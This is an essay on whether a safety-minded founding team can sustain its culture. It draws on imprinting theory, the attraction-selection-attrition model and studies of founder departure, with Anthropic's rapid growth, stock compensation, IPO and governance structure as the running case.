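# Founding imprints and the sorting of staff: can a safety-minded founding team sustain its culture?

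## What founding, hiring and culture mean here

An organization's culture is the set of values, beliefs and norms that its members share and expect one another to act on. According to imprinting theory, an organization takes on features in its first years and keeps them after the circumstances that produced them have gone. The attraction-selection-attrition model explains culture by who applies, who is hired and who leaves. Suppose that people who worry about the dangers of artificial intelligence found a company to build it more carefully than others would. If the company succeeds, hires thousands of new people and pays them partly in stock, both theories bear on what could preserve the founders' priorities.

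Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is the obvious case. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021. According to former employees interviewed for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* (Pasricha) found that Anthropic had grown from 85 staff to 300 within a year, while OpenAI had grown from 375 to 770. By November 2026, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public, it employed about 5,300 people, so fewer than one in sixty of them can have belonged to that group of 85. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) puts the employees' combined stock at an estimated $232 billion, or roughly $44 million each. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the crowd at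 the stock exchange that an "obsession with safety" had been in the company's "DNA from the start", according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). But companies have no way of passing on their culture as reliably as cells copy DNA.

### Culture, safety culture and structure

Researchers began to apply the word "culture" to organizations fairly late, and they have never quite agreed on what it means. In *Organizational Culture* (1990), Edgar Schein, an organizational psychologist at MIT, complained that people used the word for everything from common habits to the values that senior managers wished their staff had. He defined culture more strictly, as a pattern of basic assumptions that a group develops as it learns to survive in its surroundings and to hold together. The assumptions have worked well enough for members to treat them as valid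 and therefore teach them to newcomers as the correct way to perceive, think and feel.

On this view, a group of people can lack a culture. They first need some stability and a common history. An organization with constant turnover may never develop an overarching culture, though its units may each have their own, and these may clash. More than tripling a company's staff in a year makes stability and a common history much harder to maintain. The plainer definition given at the start keeps mutual expectation, the part of Schein's idea that matters most for hiring. If a thousand employees each care privately about safety but none expects colleagues to act on it, their concern does not amount to a culture.

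Schein (2010), in *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, describes how one person's opinion can become a shared assumption. He imagines a manager in a young business who responds to falling sales by calling for more advertising. Her colleagues at first treat this as a personal belief, open to challenge. If they try it and sales recover, they come to share the belief, and after enough successes they forget that anyone ever doubted it. Moral convictions, and many beliefs about strategy, can't be clearly tested by results, so they spread only as members confirm one another in them. The fear that AI could cause a catastrophe seems to be mostly of this kind, because a cautious company that suffers no catastrophe still doesn't know whether it needed the caution. The belief therefore probably depends rather heavily on who works at the company.

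Safety culture is the part of a culture that governs how much weight members give to safety when it conflicts with speed, cost or revenue. The conflict is essential to the definition because hardly anyone opposes safety when it requires no sacrifice. The term comes from nuclear power, where an international advisory group introduced it after the Chernobyl accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's list of nine traits, which ISHN's *Traits of a positive safety culture* reprints, describes ways of thinking and acting that emphasize safety, particularly when it competes with production, schedule or cost. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) applies the idea to AI developers, where it says culture should matter because senior managers make the major decisions about risk, but people several levels below them create and notice the risks. For example, an engineer who sees an odd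 test result has to decide whether to mention it.

Structure means the formal arrangements of an organization: ownership, authority, pay, procedures and reporting lines. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes safety culture as both structural and attitudinal. That definition may suit an inspector who has to check everything, but it leaves no way to ask whether formal arrangements can preserve a set of values, because it counts both as culture.

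Anthropic has an unusually elaborate structure, described in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. On most other matters, a single special share held jointly by the seven founders carries 50.1% of the votes. NPR reported that the founders, together with a majority of the voting shareholders, can dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over whether to hold back a powerful model for more tests, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralize their control. Whether they would do so depends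 on what they value, so a charter alone cannot determine in advance how this structure will work in practice.

Values are hard to observe, however, and the usual methods can give conflicting results. The computer maker Hewlett-Packard promised consensus and teamwork in its celebrated management philosophy, "The HP Way". Schein recounts that engineers in its computer division discovered they had to be competitive and political to get ahead. He does not report a survey of the division, but if there had been one, most of the engineers might have sincerely agreed that teamwork is important. A researcher would then have found support for teamwork in both the company's stated values and the engineers' answers, but would have seen promotions go to people who outmanoeuvred their colleagues. A newcomer would have learned most about how to behave from the promotions. Schein doubted whether surveys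 could measure culture at all, because whoever writes the questions has already guessed which subjects matter.

The gap can be dangerous when hazards are involved. IET's *Safety culture*, from a British professional body for engineers, describes people who know about a dangerous practice but ignore it, because everyone has always done it that way or because a complaint would be unwelcome and change nothing. These people would score well on a survey of how well they understood the hazard. Outsiders who assess AI companies often have only the companies' stated values to go on. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 75% for having a strong risk culture because its published framework mentions embedding risk-aware practices in the daily work of engineers, researchers and product managers. The developer may well do this, but the score is based only on its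 written statement.

### Two theories of where a culture comes from

According to imprinting theory, organizations pass through short formative periods, most importantly founding, in which their founders and surroundings shape them unusually deeply. An imprint is a feature that an organization acquires in such a period and keeps after the conditions that produced it have changed. If a young company is careful because its founders review every decision, nobody can yet tell whether that care is an imprint. It is one if it continues through early habits and rules after the founders leave or investors start to press for speed. If the theory is right, the first few dozen employees and the first few procedures matter much more than their later share of the company would suggest.

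The attraction-selection-attrition (ASA) model comes from the psychologist Benjamin Schneider, who argued in 1987 that "the people make the place". AURA Lab's *Attraction-Selection-Attrition Framework* describes the cycle: people apply to organizations that suit their personality and values, organizations hire applicants who resemble existing members, and people who fit badly leave. Schneider predicted that members therefore grow more alike over time (the homogeneity hypothesis), and he thought that an organization's people shape its structure and climate rather than the other way round. AURA Lab gives the example of a start-up founded by engineers with a taste for risk. Similar engineers apply, interview well because they sound like the team, and stay. Cautious hires feel out of place and leave within a year. Five years later the company needs careful operators but cannot find any, because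 it has filtered them out. The same process ought to work for founders who worry about safety, at least while that worry is the main thing applicants know about them.

The theories differ on where a culture resides. If a company replaced half its staff with randomly chosen strangers but kept its rules and routines, imprinting theory predicts that much of the old culture would survive, while the ASA model predicts that a good part of it would leave with the people. Real cases are less clear-cut, partly because founders both choose the first hires and write the first hiring rules. Socialization, the change in members' values or conduct after they join, complicates them further, since recruits may become more or less committed.

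### How employees come to own shares

Equity pay is pay in shares, or in options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance. It starts with a *grant*, in which the company promises an employee a certain number of shares. She earns them by staying, usually over several years, and this gradual earning is called *vesting*. For example, an engineer with a grant of 48,000 shares that vest in equal monthly parts over four years has earned 18,000 after eighteen months. If she resigns then, she keeps those and forfeits the other 30,000, worth about $2.5 million at $83 a share, the price in Anthropic's offering.

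Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell because there is no open market for them. One way to sell them is a *tender offer*, in which employees may sell some of their shares to a buyer at a set valuation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) described plans for one in February 2026. Nine months later Anthropic was worth more than four times as much on paper, so anyone who sold at the February valuation would have missed a large gain.

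The other way is a *listing*, or initial public offering (IPO), after which anyone can buy and sell the shares on an exchange. Tender offers and listings are both liquidity events, occasions when staff can turn shares into cash. In its listing, Anthropic (2026) and some existing holders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83, only about 8.4% of the company according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). From then on, the value of everyone's shares moved with the market. The shares opened at $111.50 on the first day and closed at $88.30 on the second, which would have taken the engineer's 18,000 shares from about $2.0 million to $1.6 million.

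She could not have sold most of them anyway. A *lock-up* is an agreement that bars employees and other existing shareholders from selling for a time after a listing, so that they do not flood the market. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. Fore reported that staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day, and that another 35% becomes eligible after the company publishes its 2026 earnings. MarketWatch, citing the prospectus, put the totals at up to 315 million shares on the first day, four batches of 303 to 353 million between mid-December and early February, and a further 1.7 billion just after the annual results. The later batches include shares held by others as well as staff. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, found that many employees could neither sell nor give away most of their shares until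 the spring.

Vesting and lock-ups both make people wait, but someone who resigns loses unvested shares and normally keeps vested shares that are under a lock-up. The 315 million shares in MarketWatch's first-day figure, for example, include shares held by former employees. The $44 million a head is a mean, and a few very large holdings pull it up. At least 400 early hires have $100 million or more, so a typical recent recruit probably has far less than the average.

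### Persistence, decisions and safety

People who disagree about whether a company has "kept its safety culture" are often debating three questions that each need their own evidence: whether the staff still hold the founders' values, whether those values still govern decisions, and whether those decisions make the technology safer.

A culture persists if its members keep the same beliefs and the same expectations of each other. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. This is the right kind of evidence, but it is thin. It comes from only five people, in a company of more than 5,000, and those who left may well be gloomier than those who stayed. Even if the culture persists, that could be simply because the founders are still in charge, rather than because of an imprint.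 The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through their special share.

Staff can also sincerely hold on to their values and still lose every argument over them. Whether those values govern decisions shows in the choices where the company gave something up for safety, such as delaying a release or turning down a contract. Amodei promised at the listing that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and that it would not bend to business or political pressure. Mowshowitz thinks that the company's filing plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and takes it to mean that Anthropic will not slow down much unless the rest of the industry does too. But the promise and the filing are both only statements, and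 a company has its own reasons for sounding normal to investors, so neither can settle the matter. The pressure on the company is easier to predict than its response. Tallarita told NPR that if a decision made for safety's sake hurts profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to push back. Cautious decisions don't prove that staff still care about safety either, because a regulator or a large customer may be insisting on the caution.

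Finally, a company may decide exactly as its founders would have wished, and the founders may still have been wrong. Anthropic's founders bet that a careful company could succeed commercially and so draw its rivals into competing on safety. Some people who share the company's fears about AI now regard it as a threat. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters, including a former Anthropic researcher, stood outside its headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build ever more powerful AI. Their alarm does not measure the risk, and they could feel it even if Anthropic's founding values have persisted and still guide its decisions. If the founders' bet was a bad one, sticking to it makes matters worse.

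A safety-minded culture is not enough without the means to act on it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from earlier technological disasters, argues that culture affects which safety actions people regard as available and legitimate but does not carry out those actions. It also argues that the elements of a culture have no predictable effect on risk. Staff willing to hold back a dangerous model still need a test that can show it is dangerous. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it could not guarantee it would correctly identify which capabilities require restriction.

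## Organizational imprinting: what persists from the founding

Organizations founded in the same period tend to resemble one another, and many still do generations later. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe observed this in a 1965 essay, *Social Structure and Organizations*, and imprinting theory grew out of it. He argued that founders can build only with the technology, capital, labour and ideas available at the time. When a new form of organization becomes possible, many people adopt it within a few decades, and the form often outlasts the conditions that produced it.

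One of Stinchcombe's examples was the building trade. Long before the industrial revolution, builders in European cities used specialized craftsmen, with a subcontractor for each craft, and agreed on a contract with the customer before work began. Construction firms in the 1960s still worked in much the same way. He also grouped American industries by when they took shape and compared their workforces in the mid-twentieth century. Farming and retail trade, which are older than the factory, still relied heavily on self-employed people and unpaid relatives. Industries from the railway age had large clerical staffs, and newer ones such as car-making had more trained professionals among their managers.

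Stinchcombe gave three reasons why an old form might last. It may still be the best way to do the work. Tradition, vested interests and the beliefs that justify it may protect it. Or the organization may face so little competition that an inferior form does it no harm. The first reason somewhat weakens the building example. Most buildings still go up on their own site to their own design, so craft subcontracting may suit the job. Stinchcombe's evidence also concerned whole industries. A building firm founded in 1950, long after industrialization, used the craft form too, presumably because it copied older firms and dealt with the same unions. Researchers need to follow individual companies to show that a company keeps what it acquired in its first years.

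### A stricter definition and some hard cases

Later researchers borrowed the word "imprinting" from biology, where it describes how goslings follow the first large moving thing they see after hatching. By 2013 they had applied it so widely that Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik wrote a review to define it. Favero, Finotto and Moretti explain in *Historicizing Entrepreneurial Imprinting* (2016) that this definition has three parts. The organization must go through a brief period when it is unusually open to influence, take on prominent features of its environment during that period, and keep those features after the environment has changed significantly.

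The optical firm Zeiss is a hard case for the idea that lasting traits are set at the founding, because its science-based design came about 25 years later. Carl Zeiss founded the firm in Jena, Germany, in 1846. He wanted to design microscopes from scientific principles instead of by trial and error, and in 1865 he asked a physicist, Ernst Abbe, to find those principles. Abbe joined the firm a year later and had a working theory by 1872. Becker (2025), in *Mechanisms of Organizational Imprinting*, used company archives to follow Zeiss from 1846 to 1990 and found that science-based design and very high precision persisted through enormous upheavals.

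Marquis and Tilcsik allow for this by treating any major transition as a possible sensitive period. That is realistic, but it can lead to circular reasoning. A researcher can notice an old feature, look up when it began, and conclude that the company must have been impressionable at the time. She needs separate evidence that the company was easy to change then. Becker has some, because Abbe's theory broke with the old way of designing lenses, he reorganized manufacturing at the same time, and the firm had not yet begun to mass-produce microscopes.

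Scientific design didn't simply reflect the environment either, since Zeiss pioneered it in the optical industry. Favero and colleagues object to the idea that the environment stamps itself on a passive organization. They draw on Victoria Johnson's study of the Paris Opera's founding in the seventeenth century. Its founder selected and combined elements from the models around him, and powerful outsiders supported some of his choices and thwarted others. This matters for founders who disagree with the rest of their industry. A company set up in opposition to its rivals' haste reflects its environment only in that its founders chose one of several existing views.

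### Path dependence, inertia and founders who stay

Suppose engineers at a twenty-year-old company write a long report on possible failures before every release. At least four explanations are possible, and they predict different things.

The most mundane explanation is that the founder still runs the company and insists on the report. If so, the report should disappear soon after she leaves. Another explanation is *inertia*, the general tendency of organizations to resist change. Inertia preserves recent habits as well as old ones, so a report that engineers first wrote in year fifteen should be about as hard to abolish as one from year one.

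*Path dependence* means that an early and perhaps accidental choice becomes steadily harder to reverse. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which typists learned because the machines had it and manufacturers built because typists knew it. On this account, the report survives because software, training and contracts now depend on its format. A different format would have worked just as well if someone had happened to choose it first.

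The founders adopted the report for a reason specific to their circumstances, such as a frightening early failure, and their successors kept it after that reason had gone. An imprint doesn't require a chance event or rising costs.

In practice these explanations overlap, and growing reliance on the report may be what preserves an imprint. But researchers can at least exclude the founder's continued presence as an explanation by studying companies whose founders have left.

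### After the founders leave

The largest body of evidence comes from *Set in Stone*, by Li, Liu and colleagues, which scored the culture of 6,917 listed companies between 2002 and 2021. The scores track words associated with innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork in the part of earnings calls where executives answer investment analysts' questions. The researchers sorted the companies into four groups by score. More than half of the gap between the top and bottom groups remained ten years later. It had shrunk from 14.2 points to 8.1, mostly in the first few years.

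A company's score in the year it listed on the stock exchange also predicted its later scores. With industry, size and other characteristics held constant, a company that scored one standard deviation higher at listing scored about 0.45 standard deviations higher afterwards. Li and colleagues then dropped every year in which a founder was chief executive or sat on the board. The link remained, but now it weakened somewhat over time. This is roughly what we would expect if early cultures persist partly without their founders and partly because founders maintain them. However, the exclusion removed only about a tenth of the observations, which weakens the test, and it treated founders with large shareholdings but no board seat as absent.

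A listing is also a late point to look for an imprint, since the median company for which Li and colleagues had founding dates was already nine years old when it listed. The link held among companies that listed within ten years of their founding, but even those had time to change before listing. By one set of estimates, the influence of the early culture would take more than 22,300 years to wear off, but that figure mostly shows how little we can learn from two decades of data about when imprints end.

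Executives have an incentive to mention integrity and teamwork when they talk to analysts, so Li and colleagues repeated the study with more than four million employee reviews from Glassdoor. Culture was persistent in these reviews too, in both private and listed companies, and it did not change significantly around the time that 374 companies went public. But safety is not one of the five values measured, so a company could keep a high score for innovation and teamwork for twenty years while its staff stopped worrying about accidents.

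Any study of long-lived companies is subject to survivorship bias. If companies whose cultures drift are also more likely to fail, the ones left to study will look more stable than companies in general. Li and colleagues therefore analysed a separate sample of companies that had left the stock exchange for reasons other than a merger, and found that lasting differences between companies explained a similar share of the variation. This partly addresses the problem, but every company in that sample had survived long enough to list, so it still leaves out start-ups whose cultures drifted and that closed before listing.

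New chief executives made little lasting difference to the scores. When boards replaced a chief executive for poor performance, culture shifted for about two years and then moved back in the third. Li and colleagues give the example of Uber, whose founder, Travis Kalanick, left behind an aggressive, "macho" culture. A year into the job, his successor, Dara Khosrowshahi, acknowledged that it was changing far more slowly than he had hoped. But they also mention that Satya Nadella fostered more innovation at Microsoft, so imprints can evidently change.

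One reason may be how fast the surroundings change. Li and colleagues cite research on national cultures by Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn, who used climate records from 500 to 1900. They found that traditions lasted better where the climate had been stable from one generation to the next, presumably because what had worked for parents still worked for their children. This is only an analogy, but if the same holds for companies, a founding culture is less likely to last in a fast-changing industry like artificial intelligence.

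#### A venture without its founders

*Imprinting Beyond the Founding Phase* (De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips, 2020) examines what a founding imprint came to mean, which scores cannot show. It is an ethnography, a study based on prolonged observation, of a social venture whose founders left soon after starting it. The researchers followed the members, the new leaders and the outside pressures on the venture. Ordinary members passed on the founders' imprint, which the researchers call *imprint reinforcement*. The venture also took on new imprints after the founding period, through what they call *imprint reforming* and *imprint coupling*. According to Becker's account of the study, people made the changes they wanted seem legitimate by relating them to the original imprint.

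De Cuyper and colleagues call the result a *sedimented imprint*, in which later layers settle on the first. The original imprint persisted, but its function and expression changed. The same could happen to a commitment to safety. A company might cite safety in its second year as a reason to hold a product back, and in its tenth as a reason for customers to buy it. Employees could sincerely say in both years that safety comes first, so a researcher who checked only whether they still said so would miss the change.

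The finding also makes it harder to say what would count against imprinting theory. According to Favero and colleagues, an imprint may persist, grow stronger, decay, or turn into something else. These outcomes cover almost any history a company could have, so "imprint" risks becoming a label for anything old. The theory can fail a test only if researchers name the feature in advance, describe its original form, and say how much change would count as losing it.

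Hindsight is a related difficulty. Favero and colleagues quote two critics, Kipping and Üsdiken, who say that many studies start from the present and look back to "a kind of stylized past". People inside a company do this too. Rival groups retell the story of its origins to win support, so the founding they appeal to is partly a product of later arguments. Dario Amodei's remark about Anthropic's DNA is much better evidence of what he wanted people to believe in 2026 than of what the company was like in 2021. An ethnography is less exposed to this problem because the researcher is there while events unfold, but it covers a single venture and offers no comparison with a similar one whose founders stayed.

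#### What happens when founders die

About 40% of founders leave before their start-ups go public, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *What Happens to a Business When the Founder Leaves*. They leave for so many reasons that simply comparing a company before and after the departure means little. A founder may resign because the company is already changing, or the board may push her out in order to change it. Haveman and Khaire (2004) note that strategy often changes after founders depart, partly because their successors tend to come from outside. These changes are weak evidence against lasting imprints, because in many cases the wish for change may have preceded the departure.

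*Founder Turnover and Organizational Change* avoids this difficulty by studying founders who died prematurely. It uses US Census data from 1990 to 2015 to compare start-ups that suddenly lost a founder with similar ones that did not, and counts a start-up as having changed if it moved to a new location or industry. A founder's death could make such a change more likely, if founders hold a company back because they are attached to how things are, or less likely, if only founders can organize a major change.

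The evidence supported the second prediction better. Losing a founder cut the chance of a major change by about 24%, according to Rice Business' *Founder Turnover Can Leave Startups Stranded*, and in a recession start-ups that had lost a founder were up to twice as likely not to make one. The effect was weaker when the departing founder had long experience in the same industry, which suggests that such founders had been helping to preserve the status quo.

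The result partly supports imprinting theory, because early choices tend to stay in place without the founder. But location and industry are very different from values, and a company may stay where it is only because nobody there can organize a move. The study also weakens the common assumption that founders who remain in charge protect what they founded. In these data, founders were more often the people who changed course. A founder who still controls a company may be better placed than anyone else to abandon its original priorities.

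### What keeps an imprint alive

Becker found that the ideas of Zeiss and Abbe became lasting features of their firm through four channels: early decisions, teaching, role modelling and formal rules. He calls these ideas "blueprints". They concerned how to do the firm's central tasks, whereas the blueprints in the Stanford study of Silicon Valley start-ups concerned employment.

#### Routines

A routine is a way of doing a task that people repeat without deciding on it each time. Zeiss had jobs and whole units dedicated to calculation and technical drawing, and the people in them routinely insisted on precision. Li and colleagues describe the economist Jacques Crémer's theory of why such arrangements last. Members of an organization share a language, facts and some simple rules, which let them anticipate what their colleagues will do. To change the culture, managers would have to change all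 of these across several divisions at once, while work continued.

The Second World War severely tested the routines at Zeiss. The firm lost all its patent documents and technical drawings, as well as many employees. American troops reached Jena before the Soviet army, and when they withdrew in 1945 they took 77 of the most important staff with them. Those people started a West German Zeiss, which recreated parts of the old organization for scientific design and precise manufacture. Because the written record was gone, the routines must have survived largely in people's memories.

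Becker chose Zeiss because its features had lasted remarkably long, so the case shows how an imprint can survive but not how often imprints do. Zeiss also had a commercial reason to keep its emphasis on precision, which helps to sell microscopes. A company may have no commercial reason to keep a routine that delays a product for safety.

#### Early hires who become managers

Founders can teach the first employees directly. Those employees often go on to train, select and supervise later ones, most of whom may hardly know the founders. Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023), in *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, measured how much the first employees matter, again using premature deaths. When a start-up lost someone who had joined in its first year, its revenue and employment were lower for at least ten years. The death of a later recruit caused only a small and temporary decline. They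 conclude that the first employees embody much of what makes a start-up work as an organization. The study measured performance rather than values, but people whose knowledge is so hard to replace are also well placed to pass on habits.

This channel can break when a founder leaves. *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that a founder's death led more employees to leave, especially in older and larger start-ups. The result for larger start-ups may be surprising, since a founder knows a smaller share of a large staff. The effect was also stronger among employees who had worked with the founder longest. If they are the people who best remember why the company does things as it does, a company that loses its founder can also lose some of the main carriers of its imprint.

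#### Outside expectations

A company's reputation can hold it to its early conduct. Li and colleagues summarize an argument by the economist David Kreps, who treats culture as a reputation for how a company will behave in situations that no contract foresaw. Employees and outsiders such as investors come to rely on that reputation and revise it only slowly. A hospital that bought software from a supplier known for caution, for example, will complain if an update arrives untested. A company therefore loses something when it breaks with its past, even under managers who don't share the founders' values.

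Expectations can change, though, and new outsiders bring new ones. The hospital's complaint counts for less once the supplier has ten thousand customers who want updates sooner. A reputation also depends on what outsiders can see, so it does more to protect a product's release date than the thoroughness of tests they never hear about.

#### Legal form

Founders can write some of their intentions into the ownership of the company. Abbe took over the leadership of Zeiss when Carl Zeiss died in 1888, and three years later he transferred its ownership to a foundation he had set up. Such an arrangement doesn't depend on anyone's memory, and later managers usually can't undo it alone. Ownership seems to matter in more ordinary cases too. Favero and colleagues cite Warren Boeker's finding that the persistence of a company's first strategy depended partly on how much of the company its founding managers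 still owned. It also depended on which department had been powerful at the start, such as research in a company that set out to be first to market.

But a legal form only preserves rights, which someone still has to use. Some forms, such as the special share at Anthropic, also keep the founders in power, which delays finding out whether the culture would last without them.

### Cultures that founders bring with them

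In *Cultural Spawning*, Ahn and Greve (2025) asked whether founders carry the culture of a former employer into a new company. They took a sample of US technology start-ups from Crunchbase, a database of young companies, and identified each founder's previous employer, which they call the parent. To measure culture, they used software that identifies cultural elements in the language of employees' Glassdoor reviews. This let them test whether start-ups incorporated elements of their parents' cultures.

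Founders did carry their parent company's culture into their new companies, though not all to the same degree. The transfer was stronger when the founder had spent longer at the parent, when the parent's culture was coherent (its elements fitted together), and when it was atypical (unlike the cultures of other organizations). Ahn and Greve start from the idea that a culture works like a toolkit, a stock of familiar ways of doing things that people use when they have to act. Someone who has spent ten years in a place with a distinctive and consistent way of working will be able to draw on it when she starts her own company.

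The similarity could have other sources. Founders often recruit former colleagues, who would bring the old culture with them even if the founder did not. A start-up needs a fair number of employees before it attracts many reviews, so those that failed early are probably missing here as well.

Li and colleagues trace founders' influence further back, to their upbringing and first jobs. Founders who started work during a recession tended to create companies with lower culture scores, while those born in racially diverse counties tended to create ones with higher scores for teamwork and respect. These results deserve some caution because most of the companies had listed well before 2002, when the data begin, so the "initial" culture measured is often that of a company already decades old. Also, founders from more religious counties had companies with lower scores for integrity, which Li and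 colleagues themselves find puzzling.

Most start-ups with several founders bring together people from different employers. In *Agreeing to Be Different*, Ahn proposes that when those employers were very different, co-founders settle their disagreements by falling back on whatever culture everyone already takes for granted, especially when they have similar power, so their company ends up rather ordinary. If so, a team that has already worked together, as Anthropic's founders had at OpenAI, should find it easier to establish an unusual culture, such as one that puts safety ahead of speed. It would probably also bring along some of the culture it meant to leave behind.

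## What happened when Silicon Valley firms changed their founders' employment models

If founders' ideas shape a company as deeply as imprinting theory holds, abandoning those ideas should damage it. In 1994 James Baron and Michael Hannan, two professors at Stanford's business school, began a study that made it possible to test this. Baron told Stanford University News Service that most of what researchers knew about managing staff came from mature firms and bureaucracies, and that he had no research to give the people who often asked him how young companies change. Their study, the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which M. Diane Burton helped to design, followed young technology firms in Silicon Valley until 2001.

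### Five ideas of how to employ people

The researchers searched two commercial directories for technology firms that were no more than ten years old and had more than ten employees (Baron, Hannan and Burton 2001, *Labor Pains*). They set the age limit because founders' memories fade, and the size limit because a firm of five people has little need for a personnel policy. In 1994 they found 676 such firms and wrote to 250, of which 109 agreed to take part. Another 42 joined from the next year's directory, along with 22 very young firms that the researchers had found in the business press, for a total of 173. The typical firm was six years old at the first visit.

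Students from the business school and doctoral programmes interviewed a founder, the current chief executive and the person in charge of personnel. They asked founders whether they had started with "an organizational model or blueprint in mind", and asked chief executives the same question about the present. Both answered in their own words. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) reports that roughly two-thirds of founders in the first 100 firms could describe a blueprint of some kind. One of the remaining founders called models "a source of failure for start-ups" and thought a company should succeed before working out its model.

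The researchers found in the transcripts that founders differed mainly on three points: why people would stay, how the firm would choose them and how it would control their work. A founder's ideas on these three points make up an employment blueprint.

The models differed first in *attachment*, the reason founders expected employees to stay. Some founders wanted employees to love the company, and one of them fondly recalled Bill Hewlett flipping hamburgers at the Hewlett-Packard picnic. Many more expected interesting work to keep people. A few relied on pay alone, including one who summed up his model as "you work, you get paid".

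*Selection* is the basis for hiring. A founder could look for the skills to do an immediate task, for long-term potential, or for fit with the firm's values and staff. *Control* could come from colleagues and the culture, from professional standards learned in training, from formal procedures, or from a boss who watched the work directly.

These options allow 36 combinations, but Burton (2001), in *The Company They Keep*, found that five of them covered 88 of the 154 firms whose founders she could classify. She argues that founders drew on familiar institutions. The engineering blueprint resembles a project team, the star blueprint a university laboratory, and the autocracy blueprint an early factory, while a commitment firm is meant to feel like a family. Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, counted how many of 156 firms began with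 each blueprint and how many still had it at the time of the interviews.

| Blueprint | Reason to stay | Basis for hiring | Control of work | Firms at founding | Same at interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | Skills | Colleagues and culture | 49 | 25 |
| Star | Interesting work | Potential | Professional standards | 13 | 6 |
| Commitment | Love of the company | Fit | Colleagues and culture | 11 | 7 |
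| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | Skills | Formal procedures | 8 | 5 |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills | Direct supervision | 5 | 3 |
| None of these | Varied | Varied | Varied | 70 | 48 |

The count of engineering firms is probably too high. Two researchers classified each interview separately, and when an answer was unclear they defaulted to interesting work, skills and control by colleagues, the combination that defines an engineering firm. A founder who gave unclear answers could therefore be grouped with one who had described an engineering culture in detail.

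Still, the blueprints had some connection with what firms did. Baron and colleagues compared them with a "factory" type, their early label for firms that relied on pay and close supervision. Within two years of starting, commitment firms were more likely than factory firms to check applicants' backgrounds and hold regular social events. Star firms were more likely to grant stock options and to make staff sign intellectual property or non-compete agreements. It makes sense that a firm hoping to become a family would choose its staff carefully, and that one built around a few brilliant scientists would try to stop them leaving.

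However, a blueprint doesn't specify what a firm values. A maker of heart valves and a maker of video games could both hire for fit and rely on colleagues to keep one another in line.

### How many firms kept the founder's blueprint

The founder's and chief executive's blueprints fell into the same category in 94 of the 156 firms (60%). If their answers had been unrelated, about 46 firms would have matched by chance, so blueprints did tend to persist. But Hannan and colleagues also report that 49% of firms changed their blueprint, which would leave only about 80 unchanged, rather than 94.

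The two figures probably differ because of the table's last row, "None of these". Each of the five named blueprints is a single combination of answers, so a firm that stayed in one had changed nothing. "None of these" covers 31 combinations, so a firm could switch from hiring for skills to hiring for potential, for example, and still belong to it. About 14 firms seem to have made a change like this, and they count as persistent by category but as changed by dimension. By the stricter figure, which is the better guide, about half of these young firms had kept their founder's ideas on all three points.

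Firms were much more likely to have kept their blueprint intact if a founder was still chief executive. Of these firms, 64.3% had changed on none of the three dimensions, compared with 23.6% of the rest. (Among firms that also supplied turnover data, the figures were 57% and 23%.) At first sight, this counts against imprinting theory, since about three-quarters of the firms run by somebody else had changed their blueprint at least partly.

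The comparison is less damning than it looks, because the researchers measured what chief executives had in mind. When a firm replaced its chief executive, they were measuring a different person's views. Where a founder was still in charge, the same person may sometimes have answered both questions, and people like to sound consistent.

The pattern was different for how firms were organized. Baron and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the same project in which the founder's blueprint predicted how many managers and administrators a firm had at the time of the visit, but the current chief executive's blueprint did not. So a founder's ideas could remain in a firm's structure after its leader no longer held them. This fits the finding by Li and colleagues that new chief executives make little lasting difference to culture scores.

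It is also the researchers' best answer to the concern that founders, who were describing plans from years before, may have adjusted their accounts to match the firm they ended up with. If they had, the current chief executive's views should have matched the current organization at least as well as the founders' accounts did. Some founders also admitted that their original ideas had been naive, which people don't usually do when they are changing a story to flatter themselves.

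Twelve of the 49 engineering firms had become bureaucracies. None of the 11 commitment firms had, although four had drifted into combinations that fit none of the five models. According to Rigoglioso (2007), who summarized the research for Stanford's business school, Hannan thinks bureaucratic and autocratic models work better as firms get larger, but that moving to them from a star or commitment model is dangerous. This is awkward for founders who want their firm to be both close-knit and very big.

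### Who left when the blueprint changed

Baron and colleagues had annual turnover rates for 101 of the firms between 1991 and 1995. At the average firm, about 13% of staff left each year. They analysed the square roots of these rates to limit the influence of extreme values. For each dimension on which the chief executive's blueprint differed from the founder's, the square root was 0.66 higher. This difference barely changed when they accounted for a firm's size, age, industry and finances.

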